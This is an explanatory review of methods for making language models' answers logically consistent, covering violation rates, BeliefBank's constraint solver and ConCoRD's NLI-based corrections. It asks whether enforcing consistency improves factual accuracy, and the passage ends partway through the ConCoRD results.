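# Enforcing logical consistency in language models: methods, and whether they improve factual accuracy

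## What does it mean for a language model's answers to be logically consistent?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their answers to related questions sometimes contradict each other. For example, Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) opens with this example.

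A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them could be true together, which was not the case for Macaw's three answers. Researchers have tried to remove such contradictions, some by correcting the answers after the model gives them, others by changing how they train the model. Many of them hope this will also remove errors, because an answer that contradicts several others is probably the wrong one. Whether it does has to be tested separately.

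Any two of Macaw's three answers are compatible, but all three together are not. A sparrow could be a bird without feet if some birds lacked feet, but the third answer, "birds have feet", rules this out. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, point out that methods that compare statements two at a time often miss such contradictions. Checking every subset is impractical for long lists, because *n* statements have 2ⁿ subsets. Asking a model to judge the whole list at once becomes less reliable as the list grows, according to *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026). One common workaround is to treat the general statement as a fixed rule. Once "birds have feet" is a rule, comparing the other two answers is enough to find the contradiction.

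### Beliefs and constraints

The working definition of a belief comes from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021). A belief is a sentence with the truth value the system gives it and a strength between 0 and 1, for example ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The strength starts out as the model's confidence in its answer. A sentence marked false counts as a belief in its negation. Beliefs in this sense are the model's answers, which may be wrong, and the definition doesn't cover what happens inside the model.

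A constraint is a rule that links the truth values of sentences, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each constraint also has a weight, because rules like this one can have exceptions (some dogs have no tail). Nearly all the constraints discussed below use one of four relations.

| Relation | Example | Answers it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow is not a bird" | both true, or both false |
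| Implication | "X is a bird", therefore "X has feet" | first true, second false |
| Mutual exclusion | "X is a bird" and "X is a fish" | both true |
| Equivalence | "X premiered on NBC" and "X originally aired on NBC" | one true, the other false |

Mutual exclusion and equivalence can both be written as implications. Two statements are mutually exclusive if each implies that the other is false (if X is a bird, it is not a fish, and vice versa), and equivalent if each implies the other. Mutually exclusive statements can both be false, since many things are neither birds nor fish, but a statement and its negation cannot.

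A model's answers can be called consistent only relative to a particular list of constraints, and that list can contain mistakes. For example, Kassner and colleagues treated neighbouring categories in a hierarchy of nouns as mutually exclusive, which they describe as an approximation.

### The violation rate

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, defined two ways of counting contradictions. The global rate is the share of all cases in which the model breaks a rule. Its weakness is that nobody can break a rule whose condition is false, so a long list of rules about fish would make any model look good on sparrows. The conditional rate, τ, leaves those cases out. In the form that Kassner and colleagues use:

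τ = (constraints whose condition the model believes and whose conclusion it denies) ÷ (constraints whose condition it believes)

Consistency is then 1 − τ.

Suppose a model gives five answers about sparrows. It says that a sparrow is a bird (true), has feet (false), is an animal (true), is a fish (false) and has gills (false). Take four constraints: birds have feet, birds are animals, birds are not fish, and fish have gills. The first three apply, because the model believes that a sparrow is a bird. The fourth does not. Of the three that apply the model breaks one, the rule about feet, so τ is 1/3 and consistency is 2/3. (The global rate would be 1/4.)

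Now compare some other sets of answers to the same five questions.

| Answers | Constraints that apply | Broken | Right answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| "Has feet" changed to true | 3 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| "Is a bird" changed to false | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |
| A fish with gills, an animal, not a bird, no feet | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 0.33 |
| False to everything | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 |

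Only the first row contains a violation. Changing the "has feet" answer removes the contradiction and makes all five answers correct, while changing the "is a bird" answer also removes it but adds an error. The model that answers as if sparrows were fish is consistent, but four of its five answers are wrong.

The last row is the degenerate case, a model that answers "false" to everything. It never answers "true" to the condition of an implication, so it can never violate one. Strictly, τ is then 0 divided by 0, but there are no violations. Li and colleagues noticed that a model could lower the global rate by not accepting the conditions, and recommended reading τ alongside it. The table shows that τ only partly solves this problem. Implications and mutual exclusions can't detect a model that always answers "false", but negation constraints can, because a model that says "false" to both "a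 sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow is not a bird" has contradicted itself.

So consistency means little without a measure of factual accuracy beside it. The share of right answers is the obvious measure, but it flatters a model that denies everything when most of the test statements are false, as in the dataset that Kassner and colleagues built. They used F1 instead. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's "true" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the true facts that the model affirms:

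F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A model that denies everything has an F1 score of zero, because it affirms no true facts. Macaw accepted too many false statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. It affirmed about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true, giving it an F1 of about 0.70.

### Two other things called consistency

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that the research they surveyed had no agreed definition of consistency, and that some definitions contradicted each other. Two other properties are also often called consistency.

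The first is sampling agreement. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question twenty times may produce several different answers. Taking the majority answer, usually called "self-consistency", is a popular way to improve accuracy. Confusingly, Mitchell and colleagues use the same word in their title for the logical property.

A language model can answer most questions correctly and still contradict itself. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 "case files", each a set of premises with several linked questions, and used a solver to check whether a model's answers could all hold at once. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, answered each question directly, 80% of its answers were right and 56% of its answer sets were free of contradiction. A majority vote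 over twenty samples raised accuracy to 86% and the share of contradiction-free sets to 63%. One would expect contradictions to remain, since the vote settles each question separately and doesn't compare answers across questions. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The second kind of consistency is giving the same answer when a question is paraphrased. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced the measure that later work builds on. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___", and had models fill in the blank. For each subject, they calculated the share of pattern pairs that a model completed with the same answer. For example, if a model completes three patterns with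 Showtime and a fourth with NBC, three of the six pairs match and the score is 50%.

The best model of that time on this measure, BERT-large, gave matching answers on 61% of pairs and was right 48% of the time. Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the most common answer for the relation. It was 100% consistent but only 23% accurate, which illustrates their point that consistency does not require correct answers. The two did tend to go together, though neither guaranteed the other. BERT-large's answers agreed on 65% of pairs for facts it got right with at least one wording, against 48% for facts it never got right.

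Paraphrase stability is a special case of equivalence in which only the wording changes. A model could pass every test of paraphrase stability and still deny that sparrows have feet.

### Three tools

Most of the methods for removing contradictions draw on the same few tools.

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin". NLI models are useful for finding constraints that nobody has written down, but their own predictions can be inconsistent. In 2019, Li and colleagues tested an NLI model that scored about 90% on a standard benchmark. They looked at triples of sentences where the model predicted that the first entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. The first must then contradict the third,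 but the model failed to predict this in about 46% of the triples. NLI models have improved since then, but they are still not a neutral test of consistency.

Weighted MaxSAT is the problem of choosing truth values when not every demand can be met. Each demand is a clause, a list of statements of which at least one must hold, and each clause has a weight. The solver looks for the truth values that leave the smallest total weight of broken clauses. Kassner and colleagues give an example with two clauses:

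- "a poodle is a dog", weight 0.9 (the model's belief)
- "a poodle has a tail" or "a poodle is not a dog", weight 0.8 (the rule that dogs have tails)

There are four ways to assign the truth values. If a poodle is a dog and has a tail, both clauses hold and the penalty is 0. If it is a dog without a tail, the penalty is 0.8. If it is not a dog, the penalty is 0.9 whether or not it has a tail. The solver therefore returns the first assignment, in which a poodle is a dog and has a tail.

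If the model also answers that poodles do not have tails, that answer becomes a third clause, here with weight 0.6. A dog with a tail now has a penalty of 0.6, which is still the lowest of the options, so the solver overturns the answer. If the model instead gives this wrong answer with higher confidence, so that its clause has weight 0.95 while the rule has weight 1.0, then a dog with a tail has a penalty of 0.95, a dog without one has 1.0, and a tailless thing that is not a dog has 0.9. The solver picks the last option, which is the correct choice given the weights, but it removes the contradiction by discarding the true belief that a poodle is a dog and keeping the false belief that it has no tail.

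A factor graph expresses the same trade-off in probabilities. Each statement is a variable that can be true or false, and each factor is a function that scores some of the variables. The score of an assignment of truth values is the product of its factors. Mitchell and colleagues give each answer a factor equal to its odds, p/(1 − p), if the assignment marks it true, and 1 if it marks it false. A relation between two answers has a factor of 1 if the assignment respects it, and 1 minus the NLI model's confidence in the relation if not.

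Suppose the model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" 0.4, or odds of 9 and 0.67, and the NLI model is 80% confident that the first statement entails the second. Accepting both statements scores 9 × 0.67 × 1, or about 6. Accepting only the first violates the entailment and scores 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. Rejecting both scores 1, and accepting only the second scores 0.67. The best assignment therefore accepts both, even though the model alone gave the second statement a probability below 0.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best assignment is the one with the smallest total penalty, which a MaxSAT solver can find.

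### How consistent are recent models?

The sparrow example and the tests built around it are old. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LogiConBench* that leading models already score above 95% on the existing datasets, including *BeliefBank*. One reason is that those datasets are shallow. *BeliefBank*, for example, has two kinds of rules, and both apply in a single step.

*LogiConBench* generates its items automatically, starting from an abstract statement p. It builds a graph by adding p's negation and p's combinations with other statements ("p and q", "p or q"), with edges that record which truth values are compatible. It then picks two to five statements that are close together in the graph, follows the paths between them, and sorts every possible assignment of true and false into consistent and inconsistent. Finally, it disguises the formulas with rewriting rules and uses templates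 to turn them into English with randomly chosen words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help a model answer.

Fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, attempted three tasks. In the first, the model has to say whether statements with given truth values contradict each other. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5 got 90% right on two statements and 87.5% on five, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 74% to 64%. In the second, the model has to list *every* consistent assignment of truth values. GPT-5 was the best by a wide margin, averaging 34% exactly correct answers with worked examples in the prompt. On five statements it scored 16%, and most of the other models were close to zero. In the third, the model has to write new statements that are consistent with each other. The best success rate fell from 84% with two groups of statements to 43% with five.

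It is easy to read too much into the 34% figure. Listing all consistent assignments is a search problem marked all or nothing, so a model can fail by missing one line without contradicting itself. Some of the low scores probably have little to do with logic. GPT-4o got 33% on the first task with two statements, where random guessing would get 50%, and Grok-4-fast often failed to produce a readable list on the second task. Chen and colleagues mostly measure whether a model can work out what consistency requires, rather than whether its own answers are consistent.

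Several newer benchmarks test this directly. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* provides 3,200 test suites for the sparrow failure, in which a model affirms the premises in separate conversations but denies what follows from them. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of linked questions. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, with 83% of its answers right but only 46.7% of its sets consistent. Much of that gap is to be expected, because a set has just under four questions on average, and if errors fell at random, 83% accuracy would leave about 49% of sets free of error. But this also means its answers were no more consistent than if the questions in each set had been unrelated.

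Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested which kinds of rewriting make a model's answers inconsistent. They put each of 350 simple questions in four further forms and counted the resulting family of five as consistent only if the model got all five right. By the definitions above, this measures a mixture of consistency and accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right and 60.3% of the families. It scored 98.7% when questions were put in the passive voice, but only 72.4% when statements like "if it is raining, the ground is wet" were replaced with their contrapositives, in this case "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". So models like this one are close to stable under rewording, but not under logically equivalent rewriting.

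More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4% but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. The larger model improved on nested negations, but on questions about "all" and "some" it began to answer "cannot be determined". It gave that answer 119 times out of 250 and was wrong each time. Gu and Chen count those answers as failures, although the violation rate does not. The older o4-mini, built for reasoning, reached 96.9%. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that belief consistency does not improve with scale alone. Further training on code and mathematics did improve it, but also increased the number of logical failures.

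The most direct evidence on the value of consistency comes from *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which had models judge the risk of bias in clinical trials. In this task, fixed rules turn the answers to a series of smaller questions into a verdict. The strongest models very rarely broke the simple conditional rules between the smaller questions, but their direct verdicts often differed from those the fixed rules produced. Across five areas of bias, GPT-5.1's direct verdict was right and the rule-based one wrong in 974 cases, while the reverse was true in 245, most of them in a single area. Using the rule-based verdict whenever the two differed would have made GPT-5.1 perfectly consistent but considerably less accurate. Revising the smaller answers instead might have made it both consistent and right, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell whether those answers or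 the direct verdict should change.

Every method for enforcing consistency involves choosing which of the conflicting answers to change, whether a solver or a training procedure makes the choice. The corrected answers agree with one another, but they may not be more accurate.

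## How does a constraint solver correct a store of the model's beliefs?

BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, corrects a model's answers after the model has given them. The model, Macaw-large, has 770 million parameters and is not retrained. Each answer goes into a permanent store, where a constraint solver can overturn it if it conflicts strongly enough with the others. Any improvement therefore belongs to the system as a whole, since Macaw on its own still makes the same mistakes.

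### The store and its rules

Each belief in the store is a sentence with a true-or-false label and a confidence, such as ("a pine is a plant", true, 0.9). The sentences follow simple templates, and the rules use the same wording, so a program can tell which rules apply to which beliefs.

The rules come from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts such as "dog, has, tail", and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Kassner and colleagues picked 121 common concepts from ConceptNet, collected the facts about their kinds, parts, materials, properties and abilities, and turned each fact into a rule ("if X is a dog, X has a tail"). They checked the rules by hand and removed the false ones, which left 1,836 implications. For exclusions, they paired neighbouring categories in ConceptNet and WordNet, which gave 388 pairs. Each pair takes two rules, one in each direction,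 so there are 2,612 rules in total.

To discourage the trivial solution of labelling everything false, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", listing every kind of animal that has a tail.

Three numbers set the balance between the rules and Macaw's answers. All the implications and exclusions share one weight, the backward rules share another, and a third number scales Macaw's confidences to make them comparable with the weights. Kassner and colleagues tuned these numbers on 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities, which they kept out of the test, and chose the rule weights that gave the highest F1.

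### One contradiction, two repairs

The solver is Z3, a general-purpose program that can handle weighted MaxSAT problems. It receives the beliefs and rules as weighted clauses, as in the poodle example. Wherever its solution differs from a stored label, the system changes the label to match.

Kassner and colleagues describe a case in which Macaw believed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. In a small version with invented numbers, the model believes that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. The two rules, each of weight 1, are that trees are plants and that plants are not vertebrates. The table gives the penalty for the four most interesting assignments under two sets of confidences, listed in the order plant, tree, vertebrate.

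| Plant | Tree | Vertebrate | What it breaks | Cost at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | Cost at 0.5, 0.4, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | the exclusion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| true | true | false | the belief "vertebrate" | **0.6** | 0.95 |
| false | true | true | the belief "plant" and the rule about trees | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| false | false | true | the beliefs "plant" and "tree" | 1.7 | **0.9** |

The other four assignments all have penalties of at least 1.35. With the first set of confidences, the repair with the lowest penalty is to drop "vertebrate", which removes both the contradiction and the error. With the second set, the model has low confidence in the true beliefs and high confidence in the false one. Keeping "vertebrate" requires dropping "plant", which in turn requires dropping "tree", but the combined penalty is still slightly lower than for dropping "vertebrate". This repair leaves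 the store with three errors instead of one, but it also removes the contradiction, so both repairs would get the same consistency score.

In this example, the solver drops "vertebrate" whenever its confidence is below the combined confidence of "plant" and "tree". So several true beliefs held with low confidence can together outweigh a false one held with high confidence. Suppose the model also believes, with confidence 0.3, that a pine has roots, and a third rule of weight 1 makes anything with roots a plant. Denying that a pine is a plant now carries a penalty of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, while dropping "vertebrate" carries a penalty of 0.95, so the solver drops "vertebrate". In the real case, denying that a pine is a plant would have clashed with many other answers, including the answer that it is a tree, so the solver correctly gave up "vertebrate".

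The first row of the table also matters, because even an optimal solution can leave a contradiction in the store. For example, if the exclusion had a weight of only 0.8, breaking it would incur the smallest penalty for the second set of confidences.

### How a rat became a cat

Adding up evidence, which gave the right answer about the pine, can also give a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver flipped the answer because Macaw also believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Through a backward rule, each such belief counted weakly in favour of the rat being a cat.

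*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the same work, explains that the model also believed that a rat is not a feline, and that the rules included "cats are felines". This rule did not prevent the mistake because it had a finite weight, so the solver could break it. Suppose it weighs 1, the model is 0.8 confident that a rat is not a cat, and each backward rule weighs 0.4. Changing the belief to "a rat is a cat" adds a penalty of 1.8, because it overrides the model's belief and breaks the feline rule. Keeping the belief adds 0.4 for each backward rule that it breaks, so five such rules are enough to make the solver change it. The store then holds that a rat is a cat but not a feline, which is both false and inconsistent.

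The trouble arises partly because the solver adds up the weights as if each were a separate piece of evidence. Having a tail and having fur both follow from being a small mammal, so together they provide little more evidence about cats than either does alone. A heavier weight on "cats are felines" would fix this case, but Kassner and colleagues found no general solution. The results remained sensitive to the number of rules and their weights, even after automatic tuning.

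### Reminding the model of its earlier answers

BeliefBank has a second mechanism, which acts before the model answers. It puts up to three stored beliefs in front of each new question. For example, Macaw answers yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no if the question follows the sentence "Swallows are not fish".

Kassner and colleagues tried two ways of choosing these beliefs. The simpler one picks random beliefs about the same entity. The other uses the rules to find beliefs that would clash with a possible answer. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, "no" would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates.

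The stored beliefs may be wrong. In one case the system gave Macaw one of its earlier mistakes, "a poodle is not a mammal", as context for a new question. Macaw then answered that a poodle is not a dog, which it had got right without that context. The order of the questions matters because an early mistake can affect every later answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a different setting in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but models that reason before answering were largely free of it. Keeping a running total is very different from answering factual questions, so it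 is uncertain how well this result carries over. If it does, feeding back unchecked answers is riskier for models that answer directly than for reasoning models.

### What the experiment found

The test covered 85 animals and plants and 12,525 statements about them. The questions arrived in ten equal batches. After each batch the solver went back to all of Macaw's original answers so far, so a bad correction made early on could still disappear later. These are the scores after the last batch, out of 100:

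| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Macaw with random reminders about the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Macaw with relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Macaw with the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Macaw with relevant reminders and the solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver raised F1 more as the store filled up, by 3 points (to 72.3) after the first batch and by 16.5 points at the end. This fits the idea that correct answers prevail by supporting each other. Consistency fell from 98.2 to 96.0 over the same period, probably because more rules can conflict in a fuller store. Reminders helped the solver most when the store was still fairly empty, adding 3.3 points of F1 after the second batch but only 0.8 at the end.

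The oddest result came from the random reminders, which raised Macaw's F1 by 8.5 points but left its consistency unchanged. The gain therefore did not come from making Macaw's answers fit the rules better. Kassner and colleagues can only speculate that reminders may focus the model on relevant facts or clarify what a word means ("a swallow has wings" shows that "swallow" means the bird).

Most of the stored beliefs are negative, and the early draft suggests that the word "not" may by itself make the model answer "no" more often. That would help, since most of the model's errors were wrong "yes" answers. A control in the final paper suggests that this effect is not the full explanation, because reminders about *other* entities, which presumably contained just as many negations, brought F1 to only about 72.

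Kassner and colleagues also tried collecting all of Macaw's answers first, then asking every question again with relevant reminders. F1 was 74.5, lower than when they gave reminders along the way, even though the reminders for each question could now come from the answers to all the others. They attribute this to the gradual version feeding back answers that earlier reminders had already improved, while this one fed back the original answers, including the mistakes.

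### How much of the gain comes from consistency?

Several features of the experiment favoured the solver, so the 16.5-point gain is weaker evidence than it seems that making answers agree makes them more accurate.

Macaw had a recall of 98% and a precision of 54%, so nearly all its errors were false statements that it accepted as true. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), which later used the same data to train a model, puts the share of true statements at about 10%. At that share, Macaw wrongly accepted roughly 1,000 false statements and wrongly rejected only about 25 true ones.

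Exclusion rules are very good at removing wrong yes answers. When two yes answers conflict under a correct exclusion, at least one of them must be wrong, and the only way to satisfy the rule is to turn a yes into a no. These rules would correct far fewer errors in a model whose mistakes were mostly wrong noes. Some newer models still handle exclusions poorly. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and on spatial exclusions the largest Gemma-3 model beat an uninformed baseline in only 24% of the examples.

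Requiring Macaw to be more confident before answering yes would also have removed some of the wrong yeses, and may have been easier than using logic, but Kassner and colleagues do not report that comparison. The wording of the questions seems to have mattered a lot too. When Mitchell and colleagues put the statements to Macaw-large using their own question templates, its F1 was 83.1 without correction. Enforcing the BeliefBank rules on those answers raised F1 to 86.2, a gain of about 3 points from a better starting point.

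The answer key also gave the solver an advantage. For each entity, Kassner and colleagues hand-labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and used the rules to work out the rest. For example, if "a poodle is a dog" is true, the rule that dogs have tails makes "a poodle has a tail" true, and the rule that nothing is both a dog and a bird makes "a poodle is a bird" false. If the store has the hand-labelled statements right, enforcing the same rules tends to reproduce the rest of the key.

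This happens even where a rule has exceptions. Suppose the rules included "birds can fly" and the test included penguins. The answer key would count penguins as able to fly, and the solver would gain a point by overturning a correct answer. Kassner and colleagues call the labels "silver" because the rules do not hold for every entity. It is unclear how many labels are wrong for this reason. The hand filtering should have kept the number down, but it doesn't make the key independent of the solver.

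*When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) shows the same problem more clearly. GPT-5.4 answered 180 questions about what follows from a formal knowledge base and got 43.9% of them right. When it answered again after being shown a logic program's verdict, it got 97.8% right. A logic program had also produced the answer key. That is a fair way to mark questions about what follows from given premises, but it can't show that the premises are true.

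The tuning of the weights is a smaller concern, because three numbers can't encode much of the tuning data, and the facts in that data concerned other entities. Still, the weights were tuned for accuracy rather than consistency, which required labelled facts. Someone without such facts would have to guess the weights, and a bad balance between them can cause problems like the one in the rat example.

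The solver may have supplied knowledge rather than removed contradictions. People had checked the rules, but Macaw may not have known them. As the early draft points out, a model that believes a swallow is both a bird and a fish contradicts itself only if it also believes that nothing can be both. Nobody tested whether Macaw believed this. If it had no such belief, the solver was correcting it with outside facts.

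Correcting some beliefs by hand can improve others through the rules. In a small trial by Kassner and colleagues, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the store after the first batch, six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher than without this help, excluding the corrected beliefs.

Removing the outside knowledge is one way to separate the two explanations. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) did this by having a larger model write its own rules. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points on three sets of questions, but accuracy changed by at most 1 point. This suggests that much of BeliefBank's gain came from having good rules rather than from consistency itself, although the comparison is imperfect because the model and the questions were different.

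### Belief stores in recent systems

Salla and colleagues apply a similar idea to models from 2024 and 2025. Their system turns each answer into a formal statement and adds it to the store. A solver then checks whether all the statements can be true together with the premises of the case. If they can't, the solver finds a small group of conflicting statements, and the system shows them to the model and prompts it for a revision, whereas in BeliefBank the weights determined the repair. Salla and colleagues' system gives priority to revisions that leave earlier answers unchanged. After two failed attempts, it drops the new answer and records "unknown".

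For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of contradiction-free sets from 56% to 94% and the share of right answers from 80% to 85%. The solver mainly improved this model's consistency, because asking it to reason step by step without a solver was enough to reach 84% accuracy. The majority vote described earlier was slightly more accurate still, but it took far more computing time and removed few of the contradictions.

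The setting is also favourable. Each question includes its premises, so nobody has to supply rules from outside. An answer is right if it follows from the premises, so a contradiction with them is always an error. The weak point is the translation into formal statements, which was correct in about 93% of the cases that Salla and colleagues checked by hand.

Some AI agents also use belief stores to remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In *NeuSymMS* (2026), a language model extracts facts about the user from conversations, and a rule-based program resolves contradictions among them. This problem differs from BeliefBank's because a user's circumstances change, so two conflicting entries may each have been true when it was recorded.

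*Belief Memory* (2026) addresses a weakness of stores that, like BeliefBank, keep only one label for each statement. An agent that sees a service time out several times may record that the service has failed, and then never consider that the fault was temporary. The paper proposes storing several explanations, each with a probability, so that a wrong first guess does less damage later.

### Contradictions that the rules do not cover

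BeliefBank can repair a contradiction only if its rules reveal it, and most of its rules link just two statements. Chains of these rules can expose longer conflicts, as with the tree that is a plant and therefore not a vertebrate, but some conflicts can't be expressed by rules that link two statements. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such conflicts can involve arbitrarily many claims. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara are each in one of two rooms, and there are three claims: Ann and Bob are in different rooms, Bob and Cara are in different rooms, and Ann and Cara are in different rooms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three would require a third room.

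It is also hard to tell when a rule applies outside the fixed templates. Kassner and colleagues quote an exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. To find the contradictions, a system would have to recognise that "the gas plants produce" refers to oxygen, and it would need rules about colours as well as plants. BeliefBank's rules for 121 concepts took a good deal of manual work, and writing rules by hand for every subject people ask about is not practical.

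## Can another model supply the constraints?

An NLI model can detect that "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow is a fish" conflict, even if nobody has written a rule about birds and fish. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues replaced BeliefBank's hand-written rules with constraints from an NLI model that compares a question-answering model's answers with each other. Their system, ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), still uses a constraint solver and leaves the question-answering model unchanged. Unlike BeliefBank, which could only mark given statements true or false, ConCoRD can also handle open questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

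### From answers to constraints

ConCoRD starts with a batch of questions. For each question, the base model, whose answers the system will correct, proposes one or more candidate answers with probabilities. A small converter model then turns each question and candidate answer into a statement, because NLI models work on sentences. For example, it turns "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Tbilisi" into "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia". The NLI model compares these statements in pairs and returns the most likely relation for each pair (entailment, contradiction, equivalence or none) with a confidence score.

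Finally, a MaxSAT solver looks for the combination of answers that scores highest under the factor graph described earlier. The score is the product of the odds of each chosen answer and, for each violated relation, 1 minus the NLI model's confidence in that relation. If a question has several candidate answers, the solver must choose exactly one.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with questions about the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia. The base model's top answer to both is Tbilisi, and its second answer for Afghanistan is Kabul. Suppose its second answer for Georgia is Atlanta, and the NLI model gives a 90% probability that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both countries. The table gives the scores for two invented sets of probabilities. In case A, the base model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.6 for Afghanistan and 0.8 for Georgia. In case B, these probabilities are swapped.

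| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score in case A | Score in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.60 | 4 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 = **2.67** | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.38 | 4 × 0.67 = **2.67** |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17 | 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.17 |

In case A the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, which makes both answers right. In case B the base model is more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one, so the solver changes the right one. Both answers are then wrong, but they no longer contradict each other.

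### Two settings and a correction

The base model and the NLI model may not be equally reliable, so ConCoRD has a setting, β, that shifts weight between them. It raises the factors for answers to the power β and the factors for relations to the power 1 − β. At β = 1 the system returns the base model's answers, and at β = 0 it ignores the base model's probabilities. In case A, the solver changes the answer to Kabul when β is below about 0.74 and leaves Tbilisi in both places when β is above that.

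ConCoRD also discards any relation in which the NLI model's confidence is below a second setting, λ. Some such filter is necessary because, as Song and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of statements. Thirty statements form 435 pairs, so an NLI model that wrongly labeled 1% of pairs as contradictions would flag about four in a list that had none.

Mitchell and colleagues chose β and λ by searching for the values that gave the most accurate answers on labelled data. For questions about pictures, they used nearly 124,000 labelled questions. ConCoRD therefore still needs labelled answers, although it needs no hand-written rules. The best β ranged from 0.07 to 0.80 depending on the base model and the task, and in one set of trials some values of β gave poor results whatever the value of λ. Someone applying the method to a new subject without labels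 would have to guess both values.

ConCoRD also changes how entailments count, because only violated ones affect the score. Suppose the base model is 90% confident that a sparrow is a bird, and the NLI model finds ten other statements that follow from this, with 0.9 confidence in each entailment. The base model accepts eight of the ten and denies two. If those ten answers stay fixed, accepting "a sparrow is a bird" scores 9 × 0.1² = 0.09, compared with 1 for denying it. The 9 is the base model's odds that a sparrow is a bird, and each of the two violated entailments multiplies the score by 0.1. Two possibly mistaken answers are therefore enough to make the solver deny that a sparrow is a bird.

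The entailment correction gives a factor of 1 only when a statement and its consequence are both true. A violated entailment still gets 1 − p, where p is now the NLI model's confidence, and any case where the statement is false gets √(1 − p). Denying that a sparrow is a bird now scores (√0.1)¹⁰, or 0.00001, so the solver keeps the belief that it is one.

The correction helped in five of the six set-ups that Mitchell and colleagues tested. It raised the F1 of Macaw-3B, which has three billion parameters, from 88.6 to 93.1, but lowered the accuracy of one picture model from 81.0% to 80.4%. It might still make the kind of mistake that BeliefBank made when its backward rules led it to label a rat as a cat, because both methods treat a true consequence as evidence for whatever entails it.

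### What the experiments found

The first test used BeliefBank's statements about animals and plants. Mitchell and colleagues also ran their solver with BeliefBank's hand-written rules instead of the NLI relations. Consistency in this table always means agreement with the hand-written rules.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large alone | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Macaw-large with hand-written rules | 86.2 | 93.4 |
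| Macaw-large with NLI relations | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Macaw-3B alone | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| Macaw-3B with hand-written rules | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| Macaw-3B with NLI relations | 93.1 | 94.7 |

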